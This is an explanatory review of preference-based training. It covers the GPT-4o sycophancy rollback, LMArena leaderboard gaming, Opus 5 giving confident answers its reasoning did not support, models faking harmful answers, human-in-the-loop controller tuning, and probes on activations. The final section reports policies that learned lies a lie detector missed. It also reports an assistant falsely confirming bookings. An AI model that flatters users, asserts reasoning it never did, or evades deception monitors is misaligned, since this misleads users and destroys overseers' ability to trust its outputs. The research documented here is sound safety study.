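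Automatic checks avoid some weaknesses of human judges, such as being swayed by flattery. But Wang and colleagues point out that a program that checks only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses and invented reasoning. Anthropic found signs of this problem when it used another model to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training. The clearest worrying pattern was that Opus 5 gave confident answers that its own written reasoning did not support.

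In one example, the model had to pick the correct folding of a paper cube. In its private reasoning, it guessed B because that was the typical answer to such puzzles. It then claimed in its reply that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, although it had never done that analysis. A program that checked only the letter would have rewarded the reply if B was correct, and a person who saw only the reply could easily have believed the explanation.

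### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI found that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what that signal was. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

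A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models. So the April change may have given more weight to a kind of data that OpenAI already used, although OpenAI's later post describes the reward as additional.

A useful reward can have this effect if its weight is too high. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary reward, but the flattering answer scores 2 points higher on a reward learned from thumbs ratings. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 20 per cent, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. At a weight of 40 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. If the two answers start out equally likely and λ is 3, ideal training gives the honest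 answer 77 per cent of their combined probability in the first case and 35 per cent in the second. OpenAI still has good reason to use thumbs ratings, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

The automated evaluations OpenAI ran before releasing the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly raise sycophancy as a concern. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called wrong.

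The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this problem because they measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had been trained partly on thumbs ratings. Users' approval was used both as a reward and as evidence that the reward had worked, as in the circular evaluations that Ziegler and colleagues warned against.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

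OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before deployment, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first post, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which resembles the delayed ratings in *RLHS*. These changes would give OpenAI more evidence about the model's outputs and their effects, but none involves inspecting internals.

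### Sycophancy in later models

Later figures suggest improvement, but they are hard to compare. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on a benchmark-results site, lists preliminary tests of GPT-5's main model. Sycophancy was 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less among paying users. These are relative changes, so readers can't tell from them how often the newer model was still sycophantic. A fall of 75 per cent could be a drop from 20 per cent of answers to 5 per cent, or from 4 per cent to 1 per cent.

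In its Opus 5 card, Anthropic tests whether a model gives in when a user insists on a claim that the model knows to be false. Opus 5 gave in more often than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview, but less often than all of Anthropic's other recent models. Mythos Preview came out before Opus 5, so a newer model isn't always less sycophantic. The test covers factual errors rather than flattery, so a model could do well on it and still praise a bad business plan.

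### Users and paid annotators

Users often rate answers about themselves. Someone with a weak business plan who asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job to pursue it may enjoy being told that the plan is brilliant. A paid annotator reading the same conversation has no such reason to approve of the answer. This difference matters more as people bring more personal questions to chatbots. OpenAI said after the rollback that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

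Developers can tell annotators to mark down empty praise, ask them to explain their verdicts, and show the same pair of answers to several of them. They can then check the verdicts against their own, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Users who press a thumbs button follow no written standard and usually give no reason. Most users probably never press it, so the ratings may also overrepresent those with strong reactions.

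However, users know what they meant by a question, and they may later find out whether the code ran or the restaurant existed. Annotators often have to guess, and an audit helps only if the auditor can recognise the right verdict.

Flattery can sway annotators too: experiments have found that people who compare answers tend to prefer those that match a user's views. The main difference from user ratings is that a developer can look for this bias in annotators' verdicts and change their instructions. With user ratings, the developer has to correct for the bias afterwards, usually without knowing which users were pleased for a bad reason. A policy trained on users' own ratings can also learn to treat some users differently from others, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users.

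In the GPT-4o episode, expert testers who knew the Model Spec well had doubts about the update, while users in the A/B tests liked it. This suggests that trained judges are better than ordinary users at noticing sycophancy, but the evidence is weak because the testers' doubts were vague and OpenAI published no figures for either group.

### Votes on public leaderboards

The votes on Chatbot Arena, which LMArena runs, provide a second public record of what people reward. Visitors vote without knowing which models they are comparing, and the site uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into ratings. Like ordinary chatbot users, the voters choose their own questions and receive little instruction on how to judge the answers.

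In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Users were confused because they didn't find it better than some lower-ranked models. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the explanation may be that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which differed slightly from the one available to users. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the released version to the site and tightened its rules.

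Surge AI reports that when someone asked the tuned version the time, it produced bullet points, bold text and emojis without giving a simple answer. The company also reviewed 500 leaderboard votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. Two people picking at random between two answers would disagree about half the time, so the figure suggests almost no agreement beyond chance. But the figure depends on which votes Surge reviewed and whether its reviewers knew which answer had won. Surge sells annotation by trained workers, so it benefits if people distrust public votes.

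Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem extends beyond one model. They analysed about two million contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score is applying best-of-N selection to whole models, with the public's votes as the reward.

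Choosing the best of several scores can raise a rating by luck alone. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model and got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points, so chance easily explains this gap. If a company entered 27 identical copies with margins that wide, the best would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, though those margins were wider.

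In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena accepts that luck can raise a score but says the effect is small and temporary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues report larger but inconsistent gains from a simulation, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena's argument is more convincing, because chance errors shrink as votes accumulate and the simulation is weak evidence of the size of the real effect.

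New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from what voters really like. If one of 27 variants uses more emojis and voters prefer emojis, it will keep that advantage however many people vote. LMArena considers this a strength of private testing, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument depends on the most popular variant also being the best, which can't be established from votes alone.

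Singh and colleagues also tested whether developers benefit from the data that the site gives them. They kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6 per cent correlation with the leaderboard's. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do well on prompts of this kind, but it doesn't measure how much human votes would change.

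Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which has entered its models on the leaderboard and began the study after noticing that one of them appeared in fewer contests than its competitors. LMArena depends on people trusting its ratings. It denies favouring large companies, saying that any developer may test several variants and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. By September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* limited the leaderboard to generally available models.

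### Tracing a failure to its cause

The best way to find out whether preference training causes dishonesty is to compare a model before and after that training. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) did this for one kind of dishonesty and found no clear effect.

Researchers gave models harmful requests and asked them to choose between refusing, complying and faking, which meant giving an answer that looked harmful but contained deliberate errors. The prompt presented arguments for each option. The researchers compared checkpoints (saved versions of a model) after supervised training on example answers with checkpoints after direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows how often each checkpoint faked.

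| Model | After supervised training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker 8B | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| MiroThinker 14B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MiroThinker 32B | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| Tülu 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tülu 70B | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| Average | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). This counts against the claim that preference training reliably makes models more dishonest, but only weakly, because the comparison covers five pairs from two model families. Two pairs never faked, and even if faking had increased in all three others, a simple test of the direction of change would have given p = 0.25, so the test could not have detected a consistent effect in this sample. The averages also combine opposite changes, with faking up 7.4 points in one model and down 7.2 in another.

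The comparison also covers only faked answers to harmful requests, which differ from flattering a user or hiding a failed booking, and the models chose from options that the researchers had spelled out. Developers can run DPO on comparisons made by models as well as by people, so the result concerns preference training in general rather than human judges in particular. Preference training may also have influenced the supervised checkpoints, since developers often use answers from existing models as examples. In a wider test of more than 80 models, Panfilov and colleagues found that some faked answers often and others almost never did, even within one family, and they could not identify the cause.

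Companies could run much more informative comparisons because they have every version of their own models. OpenAI tested the changes in the GPT-4o update separately, and each looked beneficial. It suspects that the combination caused the problem. To separate the effects of just the three changes it named (user feedback, memory and fresher data), it would need to compare eight versions of the model, one for each combination. It has not published such a comparison, so its explanation remains an informed guess. Outsiders know even less about Maverick, because LMArena said that Meta had customised it for human preference but didn't identify the training method.

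Public records also miss failures that nobody notices. OpenAI acknowledged in a September 2026 revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it was in the text they were reading. An assistant that falsely confirmed a booking, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, could receive a good rating days before the user arrived without a ticket. By then, the developer might already have used the rating in training.

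## Trials in which a person tunes a controller by comparison

Engineers who tune controllers from a person's comparisons work on a much smaller scale than chatbot companies, so a reader can follow a whole trial, from the first comparison to the finished controller. A controller is a program that turns measurements into commands, such as how hard a motor should push a robot arm towards its target. A simple controller might have one adjustable number, the gain, which sets how strongly it reacts to an error. If the gain is too low, the arm moves slowly, and if it is too high, the arm overshoots and swings back and forth.

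A computer could search for the best gain if it had a formula for good performance. Such a formula is hard to write, as it was for the backflip. In this case, speed, smoothness, energy use and safety conflict. But a person can watch two runs and say whether the second was better, worse or about the same.

### How GLISp chooses the next run

Bemporad and Piga developed an algorithm for this problem, now known as GLISp, in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions* (2019). The person first compares a few random settings. The algorithm then fits a surrogate to the verdicts and uses it to choose a new setting, and the person compares the new run with the best one so far. This cycle of fitting, choosing and comparing then repeats.

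The surrogate is a smooth curve that stands in for the person's hidden standard, much as a reward model does, except that lower scores are better. After N runs with settings x₁ to x_N, it is

S(x) = w₁φ(distance from x to x₁) + … + w_N φ(distance from x to x_N)

where φ is a bump that is highest at zero distance and fades further away. The algorithm picks the weights w so that the preferred setting in each comparison scores lower than the other by at least a fixed margin. After a tie, the two scores must lie within that margin of each other. If the verdicts contradict one another, the algorithm accepts some violations at a cost. It also keeps the weights small, which makes the answer unique.

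Always running the setting with the lowest surrogate score could trap the search near an early favourite. GLISp therefore gives a bonus to settings far from those already tried, and runs the setting with the lowest value of

S(x) / range − δ × z(x), where z(x) = arctan(1 / sum of 1/distance²)

The range is the gap between the highest and lowest surrogate scores among the tested settings. The sum covers every tested setting, so z is close to zero near any of them and grows with distance from them. A larger δ makes the search explore more.

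### Three rounds with one gain

Suppose the arm's gain can be set from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. Let φ be 1/(1 + distance²), and let the margin and δ both be 1. The search starts with gains of 1 and 3, and the person prefers 3 because the arm is sluggish at 1.

In round one, the smallest weights consistent with this verdict are 0.625 for gain 1 and −0.625 for gain 3, which give surrogate scores of 0.5 and −0.5. At gain 4, subtracting the distance bonus of 0.73 from the surrogate score of −0.25 gives −0.98, the lowest total available. The algorithm therefore runs the arm at gain 4. The arm swings back and forth, and the person still prefers gain 3.

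In round two, the algorithm refits the surrogate to both verdicts, with weights of 0.25, −1.35 and 0.70 for gains 1, 3 and 4. The surrogate is now lowest around gain 3, but the lowest total is at gain 2.5, where the score is −0.79 and the bonus is 0.20. The person watches the run at gain 2.5 and prefers it to the one at gain 3 because the arm overshoots less.

In round three, the surrogate must also be lower at a gain of 2.5 than at 3. The total is now lowest at a gain of 2, where it is slightly lower than at 2.5. The person finds a gain of 2 slower than 2.5, so 2.5 remains the best.

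| Gain | Total in round one | Total in round two | Total in round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.48 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.09 | −0.33 | −0.49 |
| 2 | −0.46 | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| 2.5 | −0.53 | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.95 | −0.44 |
| 3.5 | −0.65 | −0.61 | −0.12 |
| 4 | −0.98 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Next run | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |

The search has used five runs and four comparisons. If performance has a single peak, the best gain lies between 2 and 3. The search has so far missed any second peak at a gain below 1. If δ had been 2 instead of 1, the second round would have included a run at gain 0.

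By round three, the surrogate also scores gain 1 about a point better than gain 4, although the person never compared them. Bemporad and Piga warn against using the surrogate to predict what the person would choose in such cases, because the algorithm builds it to find the best setting and it may be wrong about other settings. A reward model has to be accurate more widely, since developers use it to score outputs that no judge has seen.

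### Labels for unstable settings

When a person compares two unstable runs, one still wins. GLISp can identify an unacceptable setting only from its losses to other settings, so it may keep testing similar ones. In *C-GLISp*, Zhu, Piga and Bemporad (2021) also had the person say after each run whether the setting was feasible, meaning safe and able to work on the real machine, and whether its performance was satisfactory.

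C-GLISp estimates the chance that an untried setting is feasible by averaging the labels of tested settings, with much more weight on close ones. It makes a similar estimate for satisfactory performance. The total to minimise becomes

S(x) / range − δ × z(x) + a × (1 − chance feasible) + b × (1 − chance satisfactory)

Suppose the person had labelled gain 4 infeasible in the example and the other three feasible. Gain 3.5 lies halfway between a feasible setting and an infeasible one, and its estimated chance of being feasible is 51 per cent. With a at 1, its total in round three rises from −0.12 to 0.37. Gain 2 has only feasible neighbours, so its total hardly changes. This calculation leaves out C-GLISp's slightly different distance bonus. The algorithm reduces a and b when the labels of tested settings are hard to predict from one another, so that a few early labels don't stop it from testing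 a good region.

In the hardest of three mathematical tests with a simulated judge, 96 of 100 C-GLISp searches ended on a feasible setting, compared with 66 for GLISp. Because of its extra caution, however, C-GLISp never got within 5 per cent of the best feasible score, which GLISp did in 28 searches. Zhu and colleagues recommend C-GLISp when infeasible runs are expensive or dangerous.

The penalty makes such runs less common but can't rule them out, because a setting is labelled only after someone has tried it. The first few settings are random, and a large distance bonus or a low surrogate score can outweigh the penalty. On a real machine, somebody still has to be ready to stop the run.

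### Keeping track of uncertainty

Preferential Bayesian optimisation (PBO) keeps a probability distribution over the performance functions that could explain the verdicts, whereas GLISp fits a single surrogate without estimating its error. The distribution usually comes from a Gaussian process, a model in which nearby settings tend to have similar quality. Each verdict raises the probability of functions that agree with it, with some allowance for the judge's mistakes. A common rule is to test next the setting with the largest expected improvement over the current best.

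One verdict leaves a lot of uncertainty about a setting's quality. Suppose each setting's hidden quality is drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a judge who never errs prefers A to B. The estimate for A's quality rises to 0.56, but its standard deviation falls only to 0.83. An untried setting C still has a one in three chance of beating A. PBO can use such probabilities to decide whether to try C, whereas GLISp's distance bonus does not depend on which settings the judge preferred.

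GLISp's simpler rule also has an advantage, because it keeps exploring even when the surrogate is badly wrong. Bemporad and Piga compared the two methods on ten mathematical problems, using a program as the judge, and found that GLISp generally came closer to the best setting for the same number of comparisons. It also needed 1 to 68 seconds of computing per problem, against 13 to 306 for PBO, although that hardly matters if each run takes minutes of a person's time. In the C-GLISp test described above, only 33 of 100 PBO searches ended on a feasible setting. GLISp's developers ran these tests with a version of PBO from the late 2000s, so the results don't show how GLISp compares with newer versions.

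Neither GLISp nor C-GLISp is guaranteed to find the best setting. *GLISp-r* (2022), a later variant, claims convergence guarantees in its subtitle. Such guarantees usually apply as the number of runs grows without limit, so they offer limited assurance to someone who will judge only fifty.

### Counting the cost of bad runs

A person testing a robotic leg brace has to walk through each bad run, whereas a bad run in a simulation wastes only time. Research on duelling bandits addresses this problem. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value. In a duelling bandit problem, the only feedback is which of two options was better.

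Theorists measure how much is lost during learning as regret, the total shortfall of the options tried compared with always using the best one. If the five runs of the robot arm fell short of the best gain by 3, 1, 5, 0 and 1 points, the regret would be 10. If an algorithm kept trying poor options in the same share of its runs, its regret would grow at a constant rate. Theorists can prove that regret grows more slowly than this for some algorithms, under assumptions about the options and the judge, so the average shortfall per run shrinks towards zero.

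GLISp is designed only to find a good final setting, so a terrible run is fine if it is informative. An algorithm designed to limit regret, by contrast, moves towards settings the person likes as soon as it has evidence for them. One such algorithm is Thompson sampling, which draws a possible performance function at random from the current probability distribution and runs the setting that scores highest on it, so it soon stops trying settings that have no realistic chance of being best.

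### A reactor and an overtaking car

*Preference-based MPC calibration* (Zhu, Bemporad and Piga, 2020) tested GLISp on model predictive control (MPC). At each step, this kind of controller uses a model of the machine to predict the next several steps, works out the best sequence of commands and carries out only the first. The engineer has to choose how often it does this, how far ahead it predicts and how heavily it penalises abrupt commands.

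The judge in both case studies was the first author, who watched the results of simulations. Each case used 50 runs, the first ten of them random, and 49 comparisons.

In the first case, the controller had to lower the concentration of a chemical in a reactor from 8.56 to about 2 kilomoles per cubic metre within two simulated days. The judge tuned three parameters, looking for a quick change, an accurate final value and modest cooling. For comparison, the researchers wrote a formula for good performance and let a computer optimise it, also with 50 runs. The two controllers performed similarly. The test is weakened by the fact that the researchers had revised the formula several times until it fitted the judge's preferences, but the result does suggest that comparisons can replace this repeated revision.

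In the second case, the controller had to keep a car in its lane and overtake a slower vehicle in a 15-second simulation. Five parameters needed tuning, and the researchers had tried and failed to write a suitable formula. GLISp found settings that, in the judge's opinion, made the car overtake safely and smoothly. The controller needed at most 0.0808 seconds to compute each command, just under the 0.085 seconds available.

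Zhu and colleagues repeated the driving task in 2021 with C-GLISp, again with the first author as judge. After 50 runs, the car's performance was feasible and satisfactory. The chosen controller looked 23 steps ahead, compared with 16 in the earlier study, and penalised abrupt commands much less. The two studies defined the controller's task slightly differently, so their results don't show which method is better, but they suggest quite different settings can satisfy the same person.

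This judge had advantages that most judges of chatbots lack. She could see the controller's commands, parameters and computing time as well as the results. In a simulation, a controller that computes too slowly for real use can still appear to drive perfectly, so someone who saw only the car's path might have approved such a controller. She also helped design the study and knew what good control looked like. Each driving study reports one search by one person on one overtaking manoeuvre, so neither shows how reliably other people would succeed.

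### Walking in an exoskeleton

The strongest evidence from people comes from trials in which the judge wore the machine. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) describes work with Atalante, a powered frame with 12 motorised joints that moves a person's legs. The researchers wanted a comfortable walk for each wearer and knew of no measurement that could stand in for comfort.

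The CoSpar algorithm builds on a duelling-bandit method that uses Thompson sampling. A wearer tries a gait from a precomputed library and says whether it was better or worse than an earlier one. The wearer can also suggest a change, such as a longer step, which the algorithm records as a preference for the suggested gait over the one just tried. In simulations with a program as the judge, such suggestions always helped.

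In one experiment, three people each tuned their step length over 20 trials, and CoSpar settled on similar but distinct lengths for them. The wearers then ranked three gaits without knowing which ones the algorithm favoured, which helps to rule out wearers simply going along with the algorithm. Tucker and colleagues report that CoSpar consistently found gaits that the wearers preferred, though three people are too few to show how often it works.

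CoSpar becomes impractical with more parameters because it keeps an estimate for every possible gait. Ten values for each of six parameters give a million combinations. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with LineCoSpar, which searches along one random line at a time through the best gait found so far. With ten points on each line, the algorithm considers at most 48 gaits on its twentieth trial. In simulations with six parameters, it took about 20 trials to reach good settings.

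Six people then used LineCoSpar to tune six parameters, including step length, step duration and the tilt of the pelvis. Tucker and colleagues found that most of the preferred gaits matched a measure of dynamic stability, in which the walker stays balanced by keeping moving, but one person's preferences matched measures of static stability. An algorithm that pooled all six people's judgements might have missed this difference.

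All six participants were able-bodied, but Atalante is meant for people who can't walk unaided. Someone with limited sensation in the legs may notice different things about a gait, or fail to notice a problem. The method can be repeated with such users, but the settings the six participants preferred may not suit them.

### Learning the objective from a simulated judge

GLISp searches for good settings directly. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, used a method closer to RLHF. They collected comparisons between pairs of recorded runs, fitted a score to them with a Bradley-Terry-style logistic loss, and used that score as a predictive controller's objective. Although the title refers to human preferences, the judge in both case studies was a simulated rule.

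The machine was a simulation of three objects joined by springs, and the controller had to bring them to rest. In the first case, the rule was to prefer the run with the lower value of a formula that the learned score could match exactly. Each controller's result below is the average value of that formula, relative to the average for a controller that used the true formula.

| Objective | Accuracy on new pairs | Average cost |
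|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| Learned from 20 pairs | 92.0% | 1.36 |
| Learned from 60 pairs | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| Learned from 100 pairs | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| Learned from 400 pairs | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| Learned from 1,000 pairs | 99.8% | 1.01 |

A few hundred comparisons were enough for nearly perfect control. But accuracy was an unreliable guide to how well a controller would perform. Random weights predicted the rule's choice 83 per cent of the time, yet produced a controller that cost 83 per cent more than the ideal one. Going from 60 pairs to 100 raised accuracy slightly while making the controller worse. (The accuracy figures are also somewhat flattering, because the researchers kept the best of 20 fits on the same test pairs.)

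In the second case, the rule preferred whichever run settled sooner and used peak force only to break ties. The learned score could not represent this rule exactly. With 20 pairs, accuracy rose from 83 to 91 per cent, but the typical settling time also rose, from 10 steps to 16. With 1,000 pairs, the settling time fell to 8 steps, but the average peak force was more than four times as high as with random weights. The researchers had removed the limit on force for this case. On a real machine, that force could cause damage that someone judging only settling times would not see.

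Cercola, Lomuscio and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization*, tested whether sensor readings could reduce the number of comparisons needed. They tuned a simulated car suspension for a simulated passenger, whose comfort depended on vertical acceleration and pitching. Their version of GLISp pulls the surrogate towards a weighted sum of the sensor readings and learns the weights from the passenger's choices. With two parameters to tune, it got close to the best setting in about seven rounds, and its final average error was about a tenth of ordinary GLISp's. The test favoured their method because the sensors measured exactly the two quantities that determined the passenger's choices.

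A second test with four parameters included settings that made a tyre leave the road, which the sensors could not detect. The new method still did better than ordinary GLISp. Cercola and colleagues describe the person here as a safety supervisor who rejects dangerous settings. But their simulated passenger knew exactly how long each tyre had been off the ground. A real passenger might not notice a brief loss of grip, especially if the ride was comfortable.

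More sensors would not necessarily correct that mistake. The algorithm sets the weight given to its sensors by checking which weight best predicts verdicts it has not yet used. If a sensor detected the loss of grip but the passenger kept approving those runs, the reading would count against the setting only if someone had fixed the sensor's weight in advance. The sensors help predict the judge's verdicts, as the torque readings did for the reward model in Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments.

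### Comparing controllers with language models

| | Controllers tuned by people | Language models trained with RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | One to six | Often billions |
| Does the judge experience the outcome? | Exoskeleton wearers do; the predictive-control judge watched simulated results | Usually not before giving a verdict |
| Comparisons | 49 in each predictive-control case | About 65,000 for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries |
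| Can the system affect what the judge sees? | Only through the machine's behaviour | Yes, because it writes the text under judgement |

The number of parameters matters most. GLISp works because a gain of 2.4 behaves much like a gain of 2.5, so each verdict is informative about nearby settings. In a large neural network, the distance between two sets of parameters is not so simply related to how differently they behave. Reordering the hidden units, for example, can move the parameters a long way without changing any output. RLHF therefore learns scores for outputs, which takes far more verdicts. Controller tuning succeeded with 49 comparisons, but that is no reason to expect that a language model could be trained with so few.

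A small controller is also much easier to inspect. Someone who knows its five parameters and has a good model of the car can calculate what it would do on another road, but nobody can do the same from a language model's parameters.

Exoskeleton wearers feel the result they are judging, so they have to guess much less about comfort. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice may not learn for weeks whether it was right. The judge in the predictive-control trial was between these two cases, because she saw the whole simulated run but did not sit in the car.

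Controllers have few ways to influence the judge. Separate software draws the plots, and an exoskeleton has no means of describing a gait to its wearer as comfortable, whereas a language model can describe its own work, as in the false booking confirmations that Williams and colleagues observed. Still, if passengers prefer a suspension setting because they don't notice the loss of grip, the setting may meet Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation.

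A person who judges a controller by short runs can miss faults that develop slowly. Suppose a badly tuned car sways from side to side, and the sway doubles every minute. In a 15-second test, a sway of 1 centimetre grows to only 1.2 centimetres, which a person looking at a plot of the road would probably miss. After ten minutes, it would reach about 10 metres. Abrupt commands can wear out a valve over months, and a gait that feels comfortable for a few minutes could strain a joint over weeks. More comparisons of equally short runs would not reveal these faults, and the judge could even prefer a faulty controller if the fault made the short run look smoother.

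Engineers can look for such faults without a judge by running longer simulations, measuring wear or analysing the equations for stability. Krupa and colleagues caution, however, that a controller with a learned objective has no general guarantee of stability. Chatbots can also have slow faults, such as encouraging a habit that harms the user over months even though the user gives a thumbs up every day. Developers have no equations to check for these faults, and a longer trial means following real people.

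## Experiments in which the training signal reads internals

Most of the failures described so far could have occurred because judges were rushed, lacked expertise or saw only part of what happened. If their inability to see internals is also an important cause, training on a signal computed from activations should produce a better policy than training on judgements of outputs alone. Several groups have tested such signals, mostly on lies, invented facts and cheating at programming tasks.

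### From activations to a training signal

Most of these experiments read activations with a probe. To fit one, researchers take outputs that they have already labelled, for example as truthful or deceptive, and run a model on each. They record the activations at one layer as a list h of several thousand numbers and fit a weight for each number:

P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

The term w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and b is a constant. If h contained only the numbers 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and a b of −1, then w · h + b would be 1.5 and the estimate would be 82 per cent. Fitting the probe changes these weights but not the model. Like a reward model, a probe can reproduce mistakes in its labels. It may also fail on a new task, as the probe that Wen and colleagues borrowed did.

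When a probe flags outputs, a developer might have an expert review them and train on the expert's labels, drop those outputs from training, or subtract a penalty from their reward. For example, if an output earns 1 point for its task, the probe scores it 0.8, and the developer subtracts twice the probe's score, the reward falls to −0.6.

That calculation treats the score as a fixed number. A developer can also let the optimiser trace the score back through the activations to the policy's parameters. As Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain, the gradient of the average penalty then has two parts:

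average of [score × gradient of log π(output)] + average of [gradient of the score with the output held fixed]

The first part makes outputs with high probe scores rarer. The second lowers the scores of unchanged outputs, so it can defeat the probe without improving what the policy writes.

In some experiments, the probe is applied to a frozen copy of the model from before training as the copy processes the policy's text. The policy can't lower the probe's score by changing its own activations, because the probe never reads them. However, like a human judge, this probe can't distinguish between two policies that write the same text. A probe on the policy's current activations could, but training can change those activations.

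### Lie detectors in preference learning

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a probe influences the labels. They used language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each has a list of facts, a user's question about them, and two replies, one truthful and one that the facts contradict. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply is that nothing has.

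The probe was fitted on 5 per cent of the data, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A simulated judge then labelled the rest, scoring an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when compared with the truth, an undetected lie is preferred 73 per cent of the time and a detected lie 12 per cent of the time (the paper gives 5 per cent). The probe caught about 91 per cent of lies when the flagging threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of truthful replies, and about 68 per cent when it was set to wrongly flag 0.1 per cent.

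Cundy and Gleave trained some policies with DPO and others with GRPO, which used eight replies per prompt and a reward model fitted to the same labelled pairs. GPT-4o then judged how often each policy lied. Three of the policies, each tested on 100 prompts, show the range of results.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Policy's replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
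| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the deception rate rose to over 85 per cent once the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies. With DPO, it stayed below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates.

With the weaker detector, the GRPO policy lied because it had found lies that the detector usually missed. A policy that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should have learned to be honest even with this detector. When the detector catches 57 per cent of lies, the average reward for a lie is 0.57 × (−1) + 0.43 × 2 = 0.29 points, compared with 1 point for the truth.

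Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the methods to exploration. A GRPO policy tries many replies and learns which score well, while DPO gets a single pair of replies for each prompt. The methods also differ in other ways. Only GRPO uses a separate reward model, and a more powerful reward model made GRPO policies deceptive over a wider range of detectors.

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was weak. When the detector caught about 68 per cent of lies, GRPO policies produced undetected lies around 90 per cent of the time at λ above 20. Deception fell towards zero at smaller values of λ, which kept the policy closer to a reference policy that seldom lied. When the detector caught about 91 per cent of lies, λ made much less difference. DPO policies trained with a similar detector lied less than 10 per cent of the time at every λ tested.

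The policy therefore became honest when the detector missed few lies, or when training gave the policy little freedom to search for undetected lies. The policy learned to evade the detector when many lies went undetected and it could both explore and move far from an honest starting point.

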